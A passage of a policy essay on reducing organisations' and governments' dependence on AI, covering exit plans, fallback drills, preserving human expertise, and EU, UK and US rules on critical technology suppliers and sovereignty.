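In the same survey, 44% said they used several suppliers to spread their risk. Having several suppliers would not help Tom, who cannot close the books without AI, or protect anyone from a failure that hits all the suppliers at once.

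### Exit plans with a tested reversal time

A written exit plan should cover both the loss of a particular supplier and having to work with no AI at all. For the second, the plan should set out which work comes first, who can do it by hand, where they will find the data, and how long the firm will take to return to an acceptable standard. The firm should measure that time in a drill. The Pentagon learned how long it needed to replace Claude only during the actual replacement.

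A plan can also weaken managers' personal reasons for leaving a faulty system on. The firm can decide in advance what would lead it to turn the system off, such as a certain number of wrong payments in a week, and give that decision to someone who did not champion the system.

The plan is easier to write than to keep up to date. If Ruth retires and nobody removes her name, the plan still looks complete even though it relies on someone who has left. The law already requires some financial firms to have exit plans, but a firm that writes one only to satisfy an inspector may never test it.

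Few organisations seem to have tested even how to shut AI down. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) reports a poll of people who work in fields such as IT audit, security and privacy. Of those polled, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI down or overriding it. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* adds that only 12% said their organisation had such a process and tested it regularly. Some of those who didn't know may have colleagues who do. The poll asked about stopping AI and not about working without it, so even an organisation in the 12% could be unable to work after a shutdown.

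Another survey, by the backup company Keepit, shows how much the answers depend on the question. Keepit announced that 94% of senior IT decision-makers were confident that their disaster recovery plan covered AI agents. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) reports from the same research that 52% had doubts about it, so at least 46% must have been both confident and doubtful. About 90% had tested large-scale data recovery at least once, and 32% tested their plans monthly. But recovering the data would not help Tom if he did not know what to do with it.

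In Flanigan's survey, 42% had contingency plans for events such as outages and price changes, but only 6% said they could lose their main AI supplier without interruption. None of these surveys reports how many organisations have had staff work without AI long enough to find out whether they can.

### Keeping junior posts as training

Practice and drills can preserve the skills of people like Ruth, but they do not produce her successor. A firm that wants one has to hire beginners and let them do work that AI could do more cheaply. If a trainee costs £35,000 a year and works without AI one day a week, those days cost the firm about £7,000 a year, minus the value of the work.

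Tom's case shows that the post alone is not enough. In a better version of his job, he would draft some of the entries himself, compare them with the AI's and explain the differences to Ruth. The firm should test each trainee separately, because some may learn much less than others, as the junior patent lawyers did.

The case for keeping junior posts rests mostly on experiments showing that people learn less when AI does the practice for them. Nobody seems to have checked whether firms that keep these posts recover faster when they lose access to AI. Trainees can leave, and a competitor that trains nobody can use the money it saves to offer them higher salaries. Firms lose less when this happens if they share the cost of training through a professional body or a joint apprenticeship scheme.

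### Making sure that someone understands the work

Some organisations will never go back to doing a task by hand but will still need someone who understands it. Before each AI-written change goes live, a software company could require a named person to explain, without using AI, what the change does, how it could fail and how to undo it. This would keep the company able to repair its own product.

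Following the rule would also take a lot of time. At the company that doubled its output, the average developer submitted 44 pull requests in April 2026. Fifteen minutes of questions about each would take 11 hours per developer per month, not counting the questioner's time. Most companies would do better to reserve the rule for code that handles money, security or data they could not replace.

Human sign-off can easily become a formality. An official who has to approve 300 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, even if she takes no breaks. Requiring her signature makes her responsible for mistakes without giving her time to find them. Before managers introduce a sign-off rule, they can work out how much time it would allow for each decision. They can then test the rule by adding known errors to the recommendations or asking her to explain a few recent approvals.

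Checking is also a skill people need to learn. Auditors of the FAA cite a review of 37 US airline accidents in which 31 involved failures to monitor the flight properly. Yet only five of the 19 simulator training plans the auditors examined specifically mentioned monitoring. An accounting firm might likewise promote Tom from making entries to checking them without teaching him how to recognise errors.

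### Tools that make people think first

An AI tool can prompt users to enter their own answer before it shows one, or it can give hints. The maths tutor in the Turkish school gave hints, which avoided most of the harm to learning. Both methods protect skill and judgement during ordinary work, without separate practice sessions.

Tools that make users think before accepting an AI's answer take longer to use, and users may resent that. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several such designs with 199 people. People were less likely to accept wrong AI advice with these designs than when they were simply shown an explanation, but they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. If a tool asks for the user's own answer first, a hurried user can also type anything to get past that step, or open an ordinary chatbot in another window. An employer can choose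 the tool its staff use, but a company selling to the public may lose customers to a rival whose tool answers straight away.

### Which skills to keep

Keeping every old skill would waste much of what AI saves. Organisations can choose which to keep by asking how bad an interruption would be, how long it would take to regain the skill, and whether people need the skill to judge the AI's work.

Let *T* be the longest an organisation could go without acceptable work before suffering serious harm, and let *R* be the reversal time if nobody had practised. The organisation should keep a skill if *R* is greater than *T*, or if people need the skill to catch mistakes that would do serious harm. Otherwise it can let the skill go. The estimate of *R* should allow for competitors hiring at the same time.

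Under the rule, only enough people need to keep the skill to provide a minimum service and check the AI, with a few spare for holidays and illness. To decide how much they should practise, the organisation can test them regularly and add practice when their results fall below the standard.

A company that uses AI to translate routine emails, such as hotel bookings and delivery questions, could manage for a few days without it. Staff could write in simple English, ask a bilingual colleague or hire a translator, so nobody would need to spend years learning a language. If a translation is wrong, the customer will usually write back to ask what it means. The company can therefore let its staff's translation skills lapse, and a second AI supplier is probably all the protection it needs. It should treat contracts and safety instructions differently, because a reader may act on a mistake in them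 without noticing it.

**Reading medical scans.** A hospital should keep doctors who can read scans without AI, for three reasons. Routine screening can be postponed for weeks, but a patient with a suspected stroke needs a reading almost immediately. Training a new radiologist takes years. Doctors also have to decide whether to believe the AI when it finds a tumour or finds nothing.

Suppose a hospital reads 300 scans a day, 60 of them urgent, and one doctor can read 30 a day without AI. The hospital would need at least two practised doctors on duty each day to read the urgent scans, plus cover for nights and leave. If it also wants its doctors to check the AI on the other 240 scans, many more will have to stay in practice.

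Doctors could practise without AI on old scans for which the hospital already knows the diagnosis. This is safer than turning off the AI for current patients, and it can be more useful. In breast screening, fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so a doctor who read 100 ordinary scans might not see a single case. A practice set can include 20 cases, and the doctor can learn straight afterwards which ones she missed.

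**Running a power grid.** A local fault may turn into a blackout within seconds or minutes. A grid operator can't hire replacement staff from the general job market, because few people know how to run a grid and each grid is different. If an AI system recommends cutting power to part of a city, someone on staff has to be able to tell whether that is necessary. The operator should therefore keep its staff in constant practice, mostly on simulators, since a drill on the live grid could cause a blackout.

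Even here, some old skills are not worth keeping. People have never been fast enough to disconnect a damaged line in a fraction of a second, as automatic devices do, so the fallback for AI in that role is simpler automation that works without it. Staff need to know how to switch to that automation, run the grid with it, and restore power if everything fails. In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies restored power within hours by sending crews to the substations to operate the switches by hand.

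## What governments can do now

The Ukrainian companies could restore power by hand because they still had crews who knew how and switches that people could operate. Keeping both costs a company money every year, but its customers get most of the benefit when power is restored.

### Why firms may keep too little fallback capacity

Suppose a bank could spend £3 million a year to keep enough trained staff to run basic payments without AI, and that each year there is a 2% chance of a long AI outage. Without the staff, an outage would cost the bank £50 million and its customers and their suppliers another £250 million. On average, keeping the staff would save the bank £1 million a year and everyone else £5 million. The total saving is twice what the staff cost, but the bank would lose £2 million a year by paying for them.

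Customers might choose a well-prepared bank if they could see its fallback capacity when they opened an account, but they cannot. A bank may also expect the government to rescue it if it fails on the same day as all its competitors. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) warns that trouble at one supplier could affect many firms or markets at once. Outside suppliers caused a third of the failures covered in the first annual report on technology failures at EU financial firms, according to Walker's *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (2026). That figure covers all kinds of technology, so it does not show how often AI was involved.

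The case for government action on AI dependence is limited to the government's own work and to services whose failure would quickly hurt many outsiders, such as payments, hospitals and electricity. Most uses of AI fall outside these categories. If a design studio loses its image generator for a week, the studio bears nearly all of the loss, and its owner knows better than any official how much protection is worth buying.

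### What existing law requires

#### The EU's rules for financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. A firm that uses an outside technology service for a critical or important function must have an exit plan. The plan has to identify another supplier or explain how the firm would take the work back in-house, and the firm has to test it.

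These duties cover AI because DORA counts any outside company that provides digital services as a technology supplier, as RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains. A bank that relies on Claude to assess loans therefore needs a plan for losing access to Claude.

DORA also lets three European authorities oversee the suppliers they designate as critical. The authorities start with registers in which financial firms list their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference in Paris on 2 December expected AI developers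 to meet the criteria in future, but gave no timetable.

The overseers can demand information, inspect suppliers and make recommendations. A supplier may reject a recommendation if it explains why. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control these powers give regulators over American cloud companies. The powers would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic would still have had to obey the US government.

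DORA also leaves out human skill. A bank's exit plan can consist entirely of switching from Claude to ChatGPT, and the law doesn't require the bank to check whether its loan officers can still assess an application without AI.

#### The UK's critical third parties

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical to the financial system. The first four it designated, from 13 July 2026, were the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says regulators can gather information from these suppliers, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them.

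In November, the Treasury designated five more firms as critical third parties, including BlackRock and Bloomberg (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine now designated is a specialist AI developer. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee had urged the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* notes. The regime could cover some AI, because Google, Amazon and Microsoft all sell access to AI models through their clouds. But it covers only the services that matter to the whole financial system. It also concerns how well suppliers cope with disruption, not whether their customers' staff could manage without them.

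Separate UK rules for banks and insurers come closer to measuring fallback capacity. Each firm has to set a limit on how much disruption to its important services is tolerable, identify the people and technology those services need, and show that it could stay within the limit in severe but plausible scenarios. Regulators could ask firms to include a scenario in which no AI model works for two weeks.

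#### The EU Data Act

The Data Act's rules on switching cloud suppliers have applied to customers in every industry since September 2025. A customer can give two months' notice, after which the old supplier must help it move within 30 days, or within seven months if the supplier shows that 30 days is technically impossible. From 12 January 2027, suppliers may no longer charge for switching.

These rules probably cover AI models that customers use over the internet, since the Act defines cloud services broadly. Customers can take their data with them, but not the supplier's trade secrets, so a firm that paid to adapt a model to its work might have to leave the adapted model behind. The Act also cannot ensure that the new model behaves like the old one, and it relies on the old supplier still operating. It would not have helped Fable 5's European customers on the evening of 12 June.

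#### US federal purchasing

In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-22, which told federal agencies how to avoid lock-in when they buy AI. Under the memorandum, contracts should let an agency move its data and models elsewhere, require the supplier to share what it knows about the system, and make prices clear. This guidance applies directly to AI suppliers, but only when they sell to the federal government. It also exempts national security systems, so it did not cover the classified networks where the Pentagon had come to depend on Claude.

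A companion memorandum, M-25-21, requires agencies to train operators of high-impact AI to interpret its output. An official could complete that training and still be unable to do the work without the AI.

### Tests, reporting and expertise

Governments could require critical services to test how much of their work staff can do with all AI switched off. A regulator could compare the firms' plans and spot when several rely on the same temporary staff, which a firm's own drills cannot reveal. The Bank of England already runs exercises in which many financial firms rehearse a disruption together, and it could run one on the loss of AI.

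Regulators should avoid punishing firms for poor results in compulsory tests, at least at first. Otherwise firms would choose easy tests, much as some pilots avoided flying by hand when managers used their flight data against them. Regulators should also keep individual results confidential, because attackers could use them to choose targets. Nobody has yet compared recovery times with and without compulsory tests, so the case for them rests on reasoning and the experience of other industries.

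Requiring firms to report their dependence on AI would help regulators decide where to test. According to Paperjam's *La BCE alerte sur la dépendance aux géants de l’IA*, the European Central Bank recommends that financial firms map their dependence on AI and cloud suppliers, and plan fallbacks across several suppliers and regions. But if firms don't share these maps, nobody can see when many of them rely on the same model. The registers that DORA already requires could also record which model each critical service runs on, how long it would take to replace, and how much of the work staff could do by hand.

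Firms would have to guess some of these answers, and their guesses might be optimistic. Tests would correct them. To limit the paperwork, a hospital with 200 AI tools could report only on the few that patients urgently depend on.

Keeping human expertise is harder to require by law, because an employer can keep a junior post and let AI do all the work in it. A government could instead pay employers when their trainees pass an exam without AI. The earlier estimate for giving a trainee one day a week without AI was £7,000 a year, so supporting 1,000 trainees would cost £7 million a year. The money should go to scarce skills that people outside the organisation rely on, such as reading urgent scans. Governments can also preserve expertise among their own staff, by having some benefits officials decide a share of cases without AI.

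### Notice and open models

OpenAI gave ChatGPT users two weeks' notice before retiring GPT-4o, and the Pentagon found six months too short to replace Claude. A law could require suppliers to give critical services perhaps six months' notice before withdrawing a model. It could also require them to keep the previous version running for a while after each new release, so that customers could go back to it, as Fable 5's customers could. Suppliers would need computing power to run the old models and would presumably pass on the cost.

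A law that guarantees six months of service before a model is withdrawn needs an exception for dangerous models, because the guarantee would otherwise prevent a regulator from shutting one down quickly. A European law of this kind also could not delay an order from the US government.

Open-weight models would protect users better from such an order. A government could keep copies of good ones, check them for security flaws, and make sure hospitals and ministries could legally run them. Those institutions would also need access to powerful servers to run large models. Mozilla's open letter *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025) asks European governments to reserve some publicly funded computing capacity for open source AI.

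Open models make it easier for a hospital to leave its supplier, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. A public collection should therefore include only models whose misuse would do limited harm, which may exclude some of the most capable ones.

### Europe's plans for technological sovereignty

On 3 June 2026, nine days before Fable 5 went offline, the European Commission presented a technological sovereignty package containing two proposed laws, one on chips and one on cloud and AI, and plans for open source software and for AI in the energy industry (European Commission, *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience*, 2026). Its figures include €200 billion for data centres by 2036, but Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) points out that most of the figures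 are targets for investment the Commission hopes to attract.

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years (European Parliament summary, *Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026). Member states would assess the risks of relying on foreign suppliers, and public bodies would follow common rules when buying cloud services. The Parliament's briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), still listed the act as a proposal on 18 November and noted that some critics, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

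#### What the Act would change

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels of protection from foreign control. Warso and Irion (2026) doubt that this would change much in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*. About 70% of public sector activities would fall into the lowest level. The second level would still allow "sovereign cloud" services that involve large American companies, like the one Thales and Google plan for Germany. The third would generally exclude foreign control, but the Commission could make exceptions for particular countries. Warso and Irion recommend that public bodies use several suppliers by default and choose open source first.

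Private firms could keep buying as they do now. Think-tank researcher Zach Meyers told Raconteur that the Act directly affects only public purchasing, and that foreign cloud companies could nearly always still sell to public bodies if they showed that they protected European interests. Companies' fears of a "buy European" law may therefore be exaggerated, and the Act may protect Europe from another suspension less than some hope.

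Members of the European Parliament want the Act both to increase Europe's control over essential technology and to help its technology industry grow, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026). A policy that serves one aim may not serve the other. For example, a subsidised data centre may help a European company grow without keeping hospitals running during a cut-off.

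#### The French Council's proposals

In its June note on the suspension, the French AI and Digital Council focuses on who gets to use computing capacity. If new French data centres mainly serve American technology companies, Europe will gain little independence, and running an American model on French soil would not stop Washington from having it switched off. The Council wants public bodies to favour European suppliers, and it wants part of Europe's publicly funded computing capacity to be used to develop advanced European models. It also wants every organisation to keep an up-to-date assessment of its risks.

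The note gives two earlier examples of people abroad being cut off from American digital services. Adobe suspended its products in Venezuela in 2019 after an order from President Trump, and Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American services after the US government imposed sanctions on him in 2025. Both cases were narrower than cutting off a whole continent, but they are partial precedents for the June order.

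The Council makes a convincing case for risk assessments, which are cheap. Its case for advanced European models is much weaker, because they would be expensive and might never catch up. *AI: Europe Doomed to Manage Its Dependence* (Szczepanski, 2026) describes a report by the think tank Digital New Deal, which examined 25 national strategies and found that most countries still depend on a few foreign suppliers of chips, cloud services and models despite huge investments. The think tank recommends managing that dependence instead of pursuing sovereignty, which it considers illusory.

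#### Whether local suppliers are worth the price

The main objection to sovereign technology is that it may be worse and cost more. Switching to it also costs money. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026), which reviews the Commission's proposals before publication, asked for the Act's summary of costs and benefits to include the cost of moving to new cloud services.

It makes more sense to use European suppliers as a working backup than to move everything to them. Supporters of a full move reply that these suppliers will improve once they have more customers. That may happen, but a hospital's patient care should not have to depend on it. If an agency spends €10 million a year on American AI and a European supplier charges 30% more, moving everything would cost an extra €3 million a year. Moving a tenth of the work, chosen from tasks that the weaker European model does well enough, would cost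 an extra €300,000 a year, and staff would learn to use the backup before they needed it.

That backup would fail if every agency turned to the same European supplier on the same day. Public computing capacity would make a good reserve for such an emergency. Researchers could use the machines in normal times, on the condition that hospitals and payment systems could take them over when needed. The hospitals would have to rehearse the switch, because software that has only run on an American cloud may not work elsewhere on the first try.

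### Barring Chinese models from sensitive work

Two House committee chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and high-risk uses in critical infrastructure. Their security concern is reasonable, since the models may contain hidden weaknesses. They can also point to the Collingridge dilemma, since a bar is easier to impose before the models spread further.

But the ban could increase other kinds of dependence. A company that has to give up a downloaded Chinese model could switch to a weaker American open-weight model, but if it rents Claude or ChatGPT instead, the provider could cut off its access.

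A narrow ban on new uses in sensitive systems would have few drawbacks. For existing uses, governments should first require companies to find out where they use the models, then give them enough time to replace them. Replacement could take six months at DoorDash, so a 30-day deadline could cause the kind of disruption that the ban is meant to prevent.

### Preserving human influence

Backups for AI would not by themselves preserve people's influence, so Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI's autonomy in some areas, and restricting its ownership of assets. They also propose taxing AI revenues at rates that rise with the amount, with the money going to the public and to subsidies for human participation in important industries.

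They expect most of these limits to be stopgaps. The more money a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that refuse the rules may grow richer than those that adopt them. International agreement would help, but competition would make it hard to reach.

Subsidising jobs that AI could do may become expensive. Suppose an AI subscription costing £10,000 a year does the work of a clerk who costs £35,000 a year. A firm would need a subsidy of more than £25,000 a year to keep the clerk, or more than £25 billion a year for a million clerks. If AI became almost free, the total would approach £35 billion a year. The clerks would still regain little influence, because workers whose jobs exist only because of a subsidy have little to threaten their employer with.

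Another group of proposals would strengthen people's influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues want faster and more representative democratic processes, better tools for forecasting the results of decisions, and requirements that AI systems or their output be easy for people to understand. Some of these would be useful even if AI never takes over the economy. For example, a citizen who can understand a benefits decision can challenge it.

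They also suggest "AI delegates" that would argue for people's interests and keep pace with other AI systems. These might help people who cannot afford a lawyer, but people would then rely on AI to defend themselves against other AI systems. It could also be hard to tell when a delegate was wrong about its user's interests or biased towards the company that made it. Kulveit and colleagues do not present any of this as a solution, and they stress that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

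### What caution could cost

Slower adoption of AI can lead to deaths and lost income. That is a good reason to reject long delays, but a poor reason to reject tests of how well people work without AI. Suppose an AI system saves ten patients a year at a hospital. Delaying it for a year to build a perfect fallback would mean ten more deaths. Switching it off for 2% of cases to test the doctors would mean about one more death every five years, and testing them on old scans would take only their time.

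Compulsory human oversight is harder to justify as a safeguard against dependence on AI. If doctors overrule a good AI system more often when it is right than when it is wrong, requiring their approval will harm patients. Regulators should compare results with and without the requirement and drop it where people make the decisions worse. Some doctors would still need to be able to take over if the system failed.

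Rules may also entrench the largest suppliers. If complying costs £500,000 a year, that is 0.05% of revenue for a company that earns £1 billion, but 10% for one that earns £5 million. The UK reduces this problem by designating very few suppliers. But banks might treat designation as a seal of approval and avoid other suppliers, although UK rules forbid designated suppliers from presenting it as an endorsement. Business Quarter reports that AI companies have expressed interest in coming under DORA's oversight, perhaps because they see a commercial advantage in it or simply because they expect to be overseen anyway.

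Governments can make entrenchment less likely by putting most duties on the hospitals and banks that use AI, and by requiring every supplier to let customers leave easily. Buyers then risk less by trying a small supplier. But a small hospital would struggle with the paperwork as much as a small AI company would, so the regulator should supply ready-made tests.

### Which measures make sense without the larger risk

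Ordinary outages, bankruptcies and orders from foreign governments are enough to justify some of these measures. Others make sense only if AI might replace so much human work that people lose their influence. A few depend mainly on relations with Washington or Beijing.

| Measure | Worth doing even if the larger risk never comes? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback tests in critical services | Yes | Tests that cost more than the harm they prevent |
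| Reporting of AI dependence | Yes, for critical services | Regulators who collect the forms and never use them |
| Paying to preserve expertise | Yes, for scarce skills needed urgently | Proof that people can relearn the skill in time |
| Notice before withdrawing a model | Yes, with an exception for dangerous models | A much higher cost of running old models |
| Keeping open-weight models available | Probably, for less dangerous models | Evidence of serious misuse |
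| Public computing capacity | Yes, for a small emergency reserve | A likelier foreign cut-off would justify more |
| Advanced European models | Doubtful | A likelier cut-off, and signs that Europe could catch up |
| Bar on Chinese models | Only for sensitive uses | Better evidence about hidden weaknesses |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | Yes, where people catch serious mistakes | AI that does better without them |
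| Making laws and AI decisions understandable | Yes | Large losses of accuracy |
| Subsidies to keep people in work that AI could do | Mostly no | Wages falling steeply across the economy |
| Limits on AI owning assets | There is little need yet | AI systems starting to run businesses alone |

Sceptics of the larger risk could support much of this list. Narayanan and Kapoor look for policies that would help even if their own view of AI is wrong. They recommend early-warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Fallback tests and reports on dependence would fit with these measures. They also worry that if only a few companies are allowed to develop advanced AI, many products will rely on the same models and share their flaws.

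The French Council is also sceptical of catastrophic risk. It attributes talk of such risk to a strategy that large technology companies started, and thinks this strategy helps them keep control of the technology and its profits. Yet it wants organisations to examine their dependence on AI as urgently as people who fear disempowerment do.

The two sides disagree, however, about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing them because they increase competition and help defenders, whereas someone who expects AI to become very dangerous may see each release as irreversible. Governments need not settle this dispute before starting fallback tests, which both sides could accept.

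Governments can also prepare for the larger risk before deciding how likely it is. A finance ministry could draft a tax on AI revenue now and agree on what would trigger it, such as a lasting fall in the share of national income that goes to wages. Drafting the tax would cost very little. If the government waited until that share had fallen, it would have to pass the tax against the opposition of much richer AI companies, whose profits it would by then rely on.
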